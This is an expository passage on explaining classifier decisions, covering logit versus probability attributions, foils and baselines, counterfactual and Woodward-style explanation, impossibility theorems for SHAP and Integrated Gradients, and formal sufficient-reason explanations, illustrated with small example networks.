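Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Adding the same function g of the input to every logit can change their gradients but leaves every probability and verdict the same. Training does not determine g, because the usual loss function depends only on the probabilities. Implementation invariance does not require the original and altered models to have the same attributions, because their logits differ.

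In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the network's probabilities unchanged. When they applied Grad-CAM to a single logit to locate a soccer ball, the altered network's map highlighted the top left corner of the picture. The map for the class "maze" highlighted the same corner. Maps computed from the probabilities highlighted the same areas as before the alteration. An attacker with access to a model repository could make such a change, and people who checked only the model's outputs would not notice it.

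One could reply that nobody has tampered with most models, and that their logit maps usually highlight sensible parts of the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation by showing that a classifier's logits can be read as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments on small photographs, gradient maps became clearer when training brought this implicit model closer to the real images, and worse when training moved it further away. A clean map from one logit may therefore show what makes a picture look like a typical husky, which need not be what made the network prefer "husky" to "shih-tzu".

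Using the probability as the score avoids the problem of the arbitrary function. A probability also depends on the rival classes' scores. That was a drawback when Simonyan and colleagues generated images, but it is an advantage for explaining a verdict, which the rivals' scores help decide. The gradient of the logarithm of A's probability is

Σⱼ pⱼ (∇f_A − ∇fⱼ),

which is a sum of contrasts with each foil, weighted by that foil's probability. In the three-logit model it comes to 0.117 × (0, 2) + 0.016 × (3, 1), or about (0.05, 0.25). Nearly all of it comes from the contrast with B, the runner-up. A probability map is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants to know why the model did not choose C.

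*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that attribution methods generally don't clearly distinguish between explaining logits and explaining probabilities. In its tests, Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities, while methods like Integrated Gradients did better with logits. Someone who picks whichever output scores best on a benchmark may answer a different question from the one the user had.

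### Foils and baselines

A baseline also gives the actual case something to be compared with, but it is another input, whereas "shih-tzu" is another output. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) uses formal logic to distinguish asking why two similar people received different credit ratings from asking why one person received this rating and not that one. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for systems that reason from stored facts and rules. In its example, a company hires Alice, who publishes on machine learning, and not Bob, who is also qualified but publishes on pure mathematics. The contrast here is Bob, a second input. If Bob asks why the system classifies him as a theorist rather than an AI expert, the contrast is "AI expert", a second class.

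An attribution can have both kinds of contrast, and the user can choose them separately. With the original three logits at (1, 1), two different baselines give:

| Question | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| A rather than B | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| A rather than C | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

In the last column, x₂ gets zero attribution because the input and the baseline have the same value for it. Integrated Gradients and single-baseline Shapley values always give zero to any feature whose value is the same in both. This fits Lipton's account well, since he holds the similarities between the two cases fixed and looks for an explanation among their differences.

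Features shared with the baseline can still matter as background. Geibinger and colleagues give an example with three statements, p, q and r. In the first situation p and q are true and r is false, so exactly two statements are true. In the second only p is true. Using the second situation as the baseline to explain why exactly two are true in the first would attribute the result entirely to q. But q makes that difference only because p is true and r is false. Their method therefore returns the difference and the shared background as separate parts of the explanation.

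Whether a baseline is good depends on what people want to know. Few people looking at a chest X-ray want to know why the model scored it higher than an all-black image. An average patient is a more natural comparison because doctors often judge a patient against what is normal, but an average over a whole dataset includes sick patients. A woman who was refused a loan may care less about the average applicant than about a neighbour who got one. If she used the neighbour as the baseline, the attribution would address the comparison she cares about.

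A poorly chosen baseline can also hide the evidence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses recordings of pressure in the gullet, where a disease may show up as the absence of normal pressure. An all-zeros baseline has no pressure either, so Integrated Gradients assigns little or no attribution to the region where the disease is visible.

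Geiger and colleagues instead generate a healthy version of the same patient's image and use it as the baseline. The map then concerns why the model found disease in this patient rather than health. On three medical datasets, these baselines gave more faithful and more clinically relevant maps than black, blurred, random or sampled ones. Geiger and colleagues also prove that the attributions are perfect if the healthy version differs from the original only in the features responsible for the disease verdict. In practice, a second model has to generate the healthy image, and its errors can enter the map. One of their two generators uses the classifier under study to determine what looks healthy, which is somewhat circular. The other works without the classifier and also outperformed the standard baselines.

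### Contrastive attribution methods

Researchers adopted output foils for language models fairly early. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) used the fact that a classifier's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the same internal numbers. The difference between two classes' weights gives one direction in the space of those numbers, and only movement along it can change which class scores higher. They removed everything else and studied which words and concepts still affected the choice.

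Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive attribution to models that predict the next word. They subtracted the score of an alternative word, the foil, from the score of the predicted word, then used gradients or deleted input words to measure how the input affected the difference. On sentences that test grammar, the contrastive attributions matched the words that determine the correct form better than ordinary attributions did. They also helped people predict which of two words the model would choose. This second result is stronger evidence about the model, because a model can choose the right verb form without relying on the word that determines it grammatically.

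For images, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort questions by foil and by level of detail. "Why husky?" differs from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", which names a foil, and from "Why dog?", which is less detailed. Fur texture may separate two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. They object that the usual tests of saliency maps track the score of a single class, and they propose four new tests.

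One of these tests takes a map meant to show why the model preferred class B to class A. It blacks out the most highlighted 10 per cent of the pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and measures A's probability minus B's at each step. A good map should make this difference rise quickly, but the difference can also rise simply because the map hides the object. In a picture of a dog, for example, if B starts at 0.90 and A at 0.05, the difference is −0.85, and blacking out the whole dog could bring both probabilities, and therefore the difference, near zero. The difference gets well above zero only if the model gives A a much higher probability than B for the altered picture, so a map that picks out the distinguishing features can still do better than one that covers the entire animal. Elisha and colleagues apply their four tests to ten saliency methods on four kinds of network.

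Output foils are well suited to explaining mistakes, because the person asking usually knows the correct answer. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a network that correctly labels one picture a Laysan albatross and wrongly labels another a frigatebird. Ordinary saliency maps highlight the bird in both pictures, so they don't show what went wrong.

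Zhang and colleagues' method works on the network's last convolutional layer, where each position in a small grid represents part of a bird photograph. It estimates each position's contribution by dampening the activity around it and measuring the drop in the score. It then replaces the most important position with a similar one from a picture the network got right, and repeats this until the verdict is correct. The positions that had to change show which parts of the bird misled the network. Zhang and colleagues call their estimates approximate Shapley values, but the method is closer to single-feature removal, since each estimate compares the full grid with one dampened copy. The patched grid also may not match any possible photograph of a bird. The method therefore gives good evidence about which internal changes would correct the error, but weaker evidence about which changes to the bird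 would do so.

### Which questions an attribution can address

Gijsbers argues that explanations have a contrast on both sides and take the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". An attribution with a foil and a baseline has the same form. If the method is complete and works on the difference between two logits, then

φ₁ + … + φₙ = [f_A(x) − f_B(x)] − [f_A(x′) − f_B(x′)].

The first bracket is A's lead over B on the actual input, and the second is its lead on the baseline. The attribution divides up the change in the lead, so it can help explain why the model favours A over B more strongly on the actual input than on the baseline.

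An attribution for A rather than B explains why A's lead changed between the baseline and the input, which may not be why A won. Suppose the model had an extra constant of 3 in A's logit. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attribution would still be (0, 2), but A would now lead by 3 at the baseline and by 5 at the input, so it would win at both. The second feature would explain why the lead grew by 2, but A would have won without it. When explaining a verdict against a foil, a safer baseline is one on which the model chooses the foil, such as a healthy version of a patient's scan.

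The relevance relation further limits which questions attributions can answer. Attributions cite only input features, so they don't show what in the training data made the model treat a feature as it does, or which parts of the network carried out the computation.

Even with a well-chosen foil and baseline, an attribution can leave out something the user needs. For the "either" and "both" networks, (0, 0) is the right baseline for asking why the verdict was "yes" rather than "no", but Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the two networks the same attributions.

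## What would have changed the verdict

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give both small networks the attribution (0.5, 0.5) at the input (1, 1), where each network returns "yes". Changing x₁ to 0 would change the verdict of "both" to "no" but leave the verdict of "either" at "yes". The attribution therefore doesn't show whether changing x₁ alone would have changed the verdict.

The philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it depends on something else, so that we can work out what would have happened if that thing had been different.

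### Woodward's conditions

Suppose the explanandum is that a variable Y has the value y. Woodward's explanans consists of a generalisation that relates changes in some variable X to changes in Y, together with the statement that X actually has the value x. X can be one feature or a group of features. The explanation must meet three conditions:

- The generalisation and the statements that X = x and Y = y are true, at least approximately.
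- According to the generalisation, Y has the value y if an intervention sets X to x.
- Some intervention would change X to another value and so change Y to another value, and the generalisation gives that new value of Y correctly.

An intervention on X overrides whatever normally determines X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of the other causes of Y. Typing a new number into one field of a loan application while leaving the other fields alone is an intervention on the model's input.

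The "both" network returns "yes" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. With x₂ held at 1, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 changes the verdict to "no", so x₁ helps explain the verdict, and so does x₂. The "either" network returns "yes" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5. Here, with x₂ still at 1, no value of x₁ between 0 and 1 changes the verdict, so x₁ alone can't explain it, and neither can x₂ alone. The two inputs together can explain it, because setting both to 0 changes the verdict to "no".

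### Applying the conditions to attributions

An attribution is a list of numbers and not a generalisation, so someone has to supply a rule for using it.

The obvious way to predict a change in score from a gradient is to multiply the change in each feature by its derivative and add up the results. In "both", where the gradient is (1, 1), this rule correctly predicts that lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 will lower the score from 1 to 0. That changes the verdict, so the gradient meets all three conditions. In "either", where the gradient is (0, 0), the rule predicts that no change to the inputs will affect the score. This is correct for any change to one input but wrong if both fall to 0. Since the rule never predicts a different verdict here, the gradient doesn't explain the one the network gave. In general the rule is reliable only for small changes, and on a smooth model a small change can alter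 the verdict only if the score is already close to the cut-off.

Integrated Gradients attributions don't always show how much the score would drop if a feature were set to its baseline value, though people may assume they do. For both networks the attribution is (0.5, 0.5), so removing x₁'s share predicts a score of 0.5. The actual score without x₁ is 1 in "either" and 0 in "both". Because 0.5 doesn't exceed the cut-off, the predicted verdict is right for "both" but wrong for "either".

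A safer rule, which relies only on completeness, is that setting every feature to its baseline value lowers the score by the total of the attributions. This is true of both networks and correctly describes a change from "yes" to "no", so it meets Woodward's conditions. But the rule uses only the total, as does the deduction of a score from its attributions, so the method that gave all the credit to an applicant's surname would also meet them.

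Shapley values are more closely connected to interventions, but they fail in the same way when used to predict the effect of removing one feature. With a single baseline, each value averages the effects of several interventions, which here are 1 and 0. To calculate that average exactly, software has to run the network on all four combinations of present and absent features. A list of those four results would meet Woodward's conditions and distinguish the networks, but averaging removes the difference between them. With n features the list would have 2ⁿ entries, so people need some kind of summary, but Shapley values don't show whether removing a particular feature would change the verdict.

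Single-feature removal answers that question better, because each of its numbers measures the effect of removing one input. Its zeros for "either" correctly show that removing one input leaves the verdict unchanged, but they don't show that removing both would change it.

### Reporting a changed input

Woodward's standard is much easier to meet for models than in medicine or economics, where it is hard to find out what would have happened otherwise. If a model is fixed and involves no randomness, anyone who can run it can change one input, hold the others constant and see what happens. There are no hidden common causes, and nobody has to guess one applicant's alternative result from other applicants' cases. This applies only to questions about the model, and it is still hard to find out what would have changed the applicant's ability to repay the loan.

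A counterfactual explanation describes an input that is close to the actual one but receives a different verdict. For example, a rejected applicant might be told, "you would have got the loan if your income had been £30,000". The features that differ between the two inputs are, as a group, a cause of the verdict in Woodward's sense, because intervening to change them together changes the verdict.

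A single changed case still doesn't show how the model treats other cases. The applicant will probably assume that £32,000 would also be enough, but with a complicated model it might not be. She also doesn't know whether £29,000 would have been enough.

A search for the closest case can miss other causes as well. In "both", lowering either input to 0.5 changes the verdict. If the method looks for a change to one feature and its distance measure counts changes to x₂ as slightly larger, it will report only x₁. Suppose that x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ her nationality. She would be told, correctly, that a different income would have changed the decision, but not that a different nationality alone would have changed it too, which might have given her grounds to contest it. Ruling out such omissions requires looking for every change that alters the verdict, including changes to several features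 at once.

### Does a mathematical function have causes?

Woodward's account is about causes, and it isn't obvious that a network has any. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that machine-learning models are mathematical objects and that explanations of their outputs are not, strictly speaking, causal. Developers use an optimisation procedure to fit a function to a data set. Software in general is also more like a specification than a physical process. A program can have bugs and a computer can malfunction while running it, so the program can't be identical to what a particular computer does.

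Causal processes certainly occur in the computer's chips, and Erasmus and colleagues based their causal-mechanical explanation of the mammogram network on such processes. Buijsman replies that people who ask about an output want to understand the function, not the electronics.

Buijsman keeps the idea of dependence but drops the requirement that it be causal. It is still true that "both" would have returned "no" if x₁ had been 0, because its score at (0, 1) is 0. Such suppositions are awkward in pure mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so he uses a theory of impossible worlds to make sense of them. Questions about a model's input are easier because they suppose a different input to the same function. Most of Woodward's definition of an intervention also carries over. A new input value replaces whatever value the feature had, and it can affect the output only through the function.

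The direction of explanation is harder to account for. People explain outputs by inputs, just as they explain a shadow by the flagpole that casts it, but the equations relating them can be read in either direction. Some philosophers answer that the input determines the output, while a given output could come from many inputs. Buijsman finds this inadequate because, given a measure of distance, a counterfactual method can return a single closest input for a desired output. He relies instead on the order of steps in any run of the program, since the input comes first and overwriting the output would not change the input.

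This answer takes its direction from the causal order of events in actual computers, so the two positions are fairly close. One can also reply that a verdict is an event with causes, such as a bank's system refusing this application on a particular day. As long as the computer works properly, running the program gives the same result as evaluating the function. The attribution (0.5, 0.5) therefore gives the wrong prediction about removing x₁, whether or not one calls the dependence causal.

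Buijsman also points to explanations that don't involve changing an input. If more women than men carry a disease, then outside a few special cases no test for carriers can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. This explains why developers face a trade-off whatever model they train. But this explanation concerns a pattern across many verdicts, and wouldn't explain why the test classified a particular patient as a carrier.

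### The impossibility theorem

The small networks are only two examples, chosen because their attributions don't show how they differ. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general.

In their set-up, a user wants to know how a model's score behaves when feature j moves by up to some distance δ from its actual value. The user compares two possible behaviours, g₀ and g₁. For example, the score might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁. Let F₀ contain every model in some class F that follows g₀ in this range, and let F₁ contain every model that follows g₁. The user sees only the attribution Φ(f) and applies a rule h, which turns it into a probability of answering "g₁". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

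- specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) for any f in F₀
- sensitivity = the lowest value of h(Φ(f)) for any f in F₁

A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "g₁" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For any rule that ignores the attribution, specificity and sensitivity add up to 1, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing.

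The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its function would get alone. Integrated Gradients qualifies, as does the common version of SHAP that fills in missing features without regard to the values of the others. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but don't prove one.

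They make two assumptions:

- **The baseline reaches outside the range.** Feature j can vary over an interval wider than the range of interest, and the baseline has some chance of falling in the part of the interval outside that range. If the baseline is the training data, a single example there is enough.
- **The class of models is rich enough.** F contains the functions that follow the behaviour of interest inside the range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can compute any piecewise linear function.

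Under these assumptions, every rule h satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

No way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

### How the proof works

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user cares about values of x from 0.8 to 1.2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). Since the baseline lies outside the range of interest, we can give f(0) any value we like without changing the model's behaviour inside the range. Here are four models that a small ReLU network could compute:

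| Model | Attribution to x | Change in score if x rises from 1 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +0.2 |
| 1.25x − ReLU(1.25x − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5x − ReLU(2.5x − 2) | 1 | −0.2 |
| 1 − 0.25x + ReLU(1.25x − 1) | 0 | +0.2 |

All four models score 1 at the input. Three have an attribution of 1, yet raising x raises the score of one, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. A user who sees an attribution of 1 can't tell which of these models produced it. The model in the last row is identical to the one in the first row from 0.8 to 1.2, but its attribution is 0.

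The general proof does the same for any two behaviours. It starts with the behaviour of interest, extends the function beyond the range with a straight line, and adjusts the line's slope until the average score over the baseline gives the required attribution. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features, each model being a sum of one-feature functions. There are infinitely many such pairs of models.

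So a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. People do read attributions in these ways. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on overall survival.

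These attributions compare the input with a baseline, which by design lies outside the theorem's range. Arguably, they were never meant to describe small changes around the input. The arithmetic is sound, since f(1) − f(0) is 1 in the first three rows. But because the comparison is with a baseline, a SHAP value is not a reliable guide to whether a slightly higher income would have helped.

### When a gradient is enough

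A plain gradient is linear in this sense but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the task of distinguishing models that barely respond to a small change in a feature from models that respond clearly. They show that the gradient can do this perfectly if the change is small enough, while complete and linear methods still can't be guaranteed to beat guessing.

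How small the change must be depends on the model. The proof relies on a differentiable function being approximately linear close to the input, and this approximation holds over a much shorter distance for some functions than for others. For example, a constant model and a model that is flat at the input but climbs steeply just beyond it both have a gradient of zero at the input. No single distance δ works for all differentiable models, so a user needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change before relying on the gradient over a particular distance.

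### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, but a bank uses only one. Training might never produce functions like those in the table. The worst case still matters to someone who doesn't know which model she is dealing with, but a method without a guarantee could work well nearly all the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with a calculation for models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2, and a is drawn from a normal distribution. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply. Yet under their conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees in sign with the slope 25 to 50 per cent of the time.

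They then tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data about wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing or everyday objects. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions on 20 test examples. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 per cent, depending on the dataset.

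The attributions had to answer two questions about each feature:

- **Recourse:** would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it?
- **Spurious features:** does the output respond strongly to changes in the feature?

To find the right answers, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of each example and moved the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They compared the average output after increases with the average after decreases, and measured how much the output varied. The recourse test used the attribution's sign and size, and the test for spurious features used only its size. They tried 40 thresholds, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain the results.

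SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum value. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better than guessing but also failed in many cases. These were plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

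These results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to strange functions that nobody would train. The evidence from tabular data is more relevant than the evidence from images, because someone might want to change a single field, such as income. The image test sampled ten pixels and changed them one at a time, but people usually use a saliency map to learn about a whole object or region. Poor results for single pixels don't show that the map is equally poor for objects or regions.

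### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model has a simpler way to find out how it responds to a change, which is to make the change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how well this works for models whose score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. To find out whether moving a feature by up to δ can affect the score by at least ε, one can try n random values in that range. In their version of the task, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

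1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If ε is a tenth of Lδ, ten tries will detect the effect about 89 per cent of the time. Testing changes to several features together takes far more tries, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. In the paper's example with ten pixels of a watermark, a 90 per cent chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model. That is slow for a large model but possible, whereas no number of attributions from the same input would provide the guarantee.

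Users can answer one specific question with this method, but it doesn't show everything that mattered to the verdict. Bilodeau and colleagues think users should decide what they want to know before choosing a method.

Some attributions are meant to point people towards a change that would alter the decision. Many researchers also want attributions to be robust, so that a tiny change in the input doesn't greatly change the attribution. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no single method can meet both goals for all models.

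Suppose a model accepts people whose value for some feature is below −1 or above 1. Someone at −0.01 should move down and someone at 0.01 should move up, but a robust method must give them almost the same advice because they are almost identical. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and their result also covers counterfactual explanations. One way around the problem is to return several attributions, which here would show the person that either direction would work.

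### What an attribution adds to the verdict

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation tells people anything about the model's other predictions that they couldn't infer from its output on the input being explained. This is a weaker requirement than giving a correct answer about recourse.

Suppose a person knows that the model f belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees. After seeing f's score at the input x₀, she can rule out every function in F with a different score there. The remaining functions form the set F_predict. The explanation then lets her rule out every function in F_predict that would have received a different explanation at x₀, which leaves a smaller set, F_explain.

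Günther and colleagues imagine drawing n other inputs at random and listing the combinations of predictions that the functions in F_predict and F_explain could each give. An explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is some chance that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. If the two sets always allow the same combinations, the explanation is uninformative, even if it rules out a few functions.

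Suppose someone knows that a model is one of the two small networks, "either" or "both". The two networks each score 1 at (1, 1), so the score doesn't show which one it is. The gradient does, because it is (0, 0) for one and (1, 1) for the other. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish the two, because they give the same attributions for each.

In realistic cases the person knows much less about the model. Günther and colleagues prove the following results for tabular data with continuous features. Their results on SHAP concern the version covered by the impossibility theorem.

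| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny ripples added | linear functions; functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | decision trees with limited depth |

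If a function's slope can change only gradually, a different gradient at an input also changes the predictions nearby. Limiting only the size of the slope isn't enough to make gradients informative, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to the input. The function could then have any permitted gradient at the input without its predictions changing at the sampled inputs.

SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled point in a tiny region where no point shares a feature value with the input. It can then give the sampled points any predictions without changing the SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels of splits can return no more than 2ᴷ different values, so it can't do this for arbitrarily many sampled points.

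The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, because SHAP describes such models perfectly. If the score is g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), the SHAP value of feature j is exactly gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. An applicant could learn precisely how much her income contributed compared with the average. But if gⱼ can jump up and down without limit, its value at her income is no reliable guide to its value at a slightly higher one, so even a completely accurate attribution for her actual input may not help her work out what would have changed the verdict.

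Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues show that the negative results hold for any finite number of inputs, because a rich enough class of functions includes ones that match all the explanations and still make any predictions on other inputs.

### What extra knowledge makes the difference

The negative results of Günther and colleagues depend on a demand for certainty. They count an explanation as uninformative if, for each combination of predictions, some function in the class could give it, however unlikely training is to produce that function. Someone with good reason to expect smooth models may learn something from a gradient even if she can't rule out a sudden jump. Günther and colleagues leave a version of their theory based on high probability to future research. In the experiments with trained networks, gradients did well on some of the tables,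 which suggests that such expectations sometimes help but aren't reliable.

Meeting the standard also guarantees little. An explanation is informative if it rules out even a few predictions very close to the input, which may not help someone who wants a different verdict. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

A gradient can give a reliable prediction when combined with a limit on how fast the slope changes. Suppose a model's score is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.5 and the derivative with respect to one feature is 0.5. If that derivative changes by at most β for each unit of change in the feature, then lowering the feature by d gives a score within βd²/2 of 0.8 − 0.5d. For d = 0.7, the estimate is 0.45. If β is 0.1, the score must lie between about 0.43 and 0.47, so the verdict will change, and the gradient and the limit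 together meet Woodward's conditions. If β is 1, the score could be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.70, so the verdict might or might not change.

A counterfactual explanation can also come with a guarantee that the reported input is the closest one with a different verdict. Every closer input then has the same verdict as the original. Günther and colleagues prove that an explanation with this guarantee is informative even for arbitrarily deep trees and for all continuous functions. Without the guarantee, the person learns only the verdict at one other point, which is uninformative for the same classes. The search methods used in practice generally don't provide this guarantee.

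Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and finding bugs. A developer who sees that a newsgroup classifier gives weight to the word "Posting" can delete the word and rerun the classifier to find out whether it made a difference. An applicant who receives a list of SHAP values from a bank usually can't run the model. To learn what would have changed her verdict, she needs the bank to test the changes she asks about, or to tell her enough about the model's limits to predict the effects of those changes.

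## Sufficient reasons and inference to the best explanation

A bank could tell a rejected applicant which of her details were enough to settle the decision, whatever the rest of the form contained. Researchers who explain models with formal logic call such a set of details an abductive explanation. Philosophers instead use "abduction" to mean reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The logical notion gives a standard for judging attributions, and the philosophical notion suggests a more modest use for them.

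### Sufficient sets and reversing sets

Let x be the actual input and V(x) the model's verdict on it. A set S of features is enough for the verdict if

for every permitted input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then V(z) = V(x).

A sufficient set is a set that is enough for the verdict but stops being enough if any feature is left out. Similarly, a set R can reverse the verdict if

for some permitted input z: zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside R, and V(z) ≠ V(x).

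A reversing set is a set that can do this and contains no smaller set that can. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the two small networks have these sets at (1, 1):

| Network | Sufficient sets | Reversing sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Either" | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| "Both" | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |

Whether a set is sufficient depends on which inputs are permitted. The sets are the same if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, but if x₂ could fall to −1, x₁ = 1 would no longer guarantee a "yes" from "either".

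Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every reversing set. Otherwise one could change the features in the reversing set while holding the sufficient set fixed, and the verdict would have to both change and stay the same. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives the example of an automaton, a simple machine that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. This one rejects "accc" but accepts "bccc" and "abcd". The reversing sets are the first letter alone, and the second and fourth letters together. To guarantee rejection, one has to fix at least one letter from each, so the sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. In general, the sufficient sets are exactly the smallest sets that contain a feature from every reversing set, and vice versa, so a program that has found all the sets of one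 kind can work out the other kind.

On Hempel's account, an explanation can include an irrelevant premise, like the hex on the salt, because the deduction is still valid. A sufficient set avoids this problem because it can't contain an irrelevant feature.

A sufficient set still doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. Another of Cuartas Granada and colleagues' automata accepts "bbbbb" and reaches an accepting state after two letters, so someone following the run might cite those two. But the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in third place, so the third letter is sufficient by itself. Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the example to show that tracing a computation doesn't isolate the letters that matter. Conversely, someone who knows only that the third letter is sufficient can't tell that the automaton was already in an accepting state when it read that letter.

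### Turning the sets into an attribution

A model can have a great many sufficient sets for one verdict, so people may want a summary. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes scoring each feature by the proportion of sufficient sets that contain it. For "either", each input is in one of the two sets, so it gets 0.5. For "both", the only set contains both inputs, so each gets 1. Formal feature attribution therefore distinguishes the two networks, unlike Integrated Gradients and single-baseline Shapley values.

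It can do so because its numbers need not add up to a fixed total. A weighted version divides each set's credit among its members, so its numbers always add up to 1. This version gives every input 0.5 in both networks. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) identifies the plain version with the Holler–Packel index and the weighted version with the Deegan–Packel index, both of which measure the power of voters.

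Even the plain version loses information. Suppose one model returns "yes" if features 1 and 2 both equal 1 or features 3 and 4 both equal 1. A second model uses the same rule but pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. When all four features equal 1, each feature gets 0.5 in both models. Setting features 1 and 3 to 0 changes the first model's verdict but not the second's. A reader could predict this difference from the lists of sufficient sets but not from the proportions.

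### The logical case against SHAP

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that even exact SHAP values can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. One of their examples has two inputs and these scores:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 |
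| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 |

At (1, 1) the score is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees that score whatever x₂ is, so by their standard only x₁ is relevant. With all four inputs equally likely, fixing x₁ first raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after x₂ lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1. These two effects cancel, so x₁ gets a SHAP value of 0. By the same method, x₂ gets 0.25.

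*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar failures in continuous models, including ones with a limit on how fast the score can change. These failures can be constructed by adjusting the scores of inputs unlike the one being explained until the averages reach the desired values. The proof of the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods uses much the same freedom to adjust the model elsewhere.

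The lesson of the two-input example depends partly on what one wants to explain. Marques-Silva and colleagues ask what guarantees a score of exactly 1. If the verdict is "yes" for any score above 0.5, only (0, 0) gets a "no", and the model behaves like "either". Then x₂ = 1 is also enough for the verdict, so it should get some credit, as it does under SHAP. But x₁ = 1 is enough too, and it still gets 0. The SHAP values correctly divide the gap between the actual and average scores, but anyone who took the zero to mean that x₁ didn't matter to the verdict would be mistaken.

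Marques-Silva and colleagues' remedy, nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the worth of a set of features to 1 if the set is sufficient for the verdict and 0 if it isn't. A feature's value is then the share of arrival orders in which the set becomes sufficient when that feature arrives. In the example with four scores, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Irrelevant features always get 0.

The correction removes one fault, but it gives each input 0.5 in both small networks, so it can't distinguish them. The first input to arrive always completes a sufficient set in "either", the second always does in "both", and each input is equally likely to arrive first or second. Ordinary SHAP can distinguish the networks if its background is all four 0/1 inputs instead of (0, 0) alone. It then gives each input 1/8 in "either" and 3/8 in "both".

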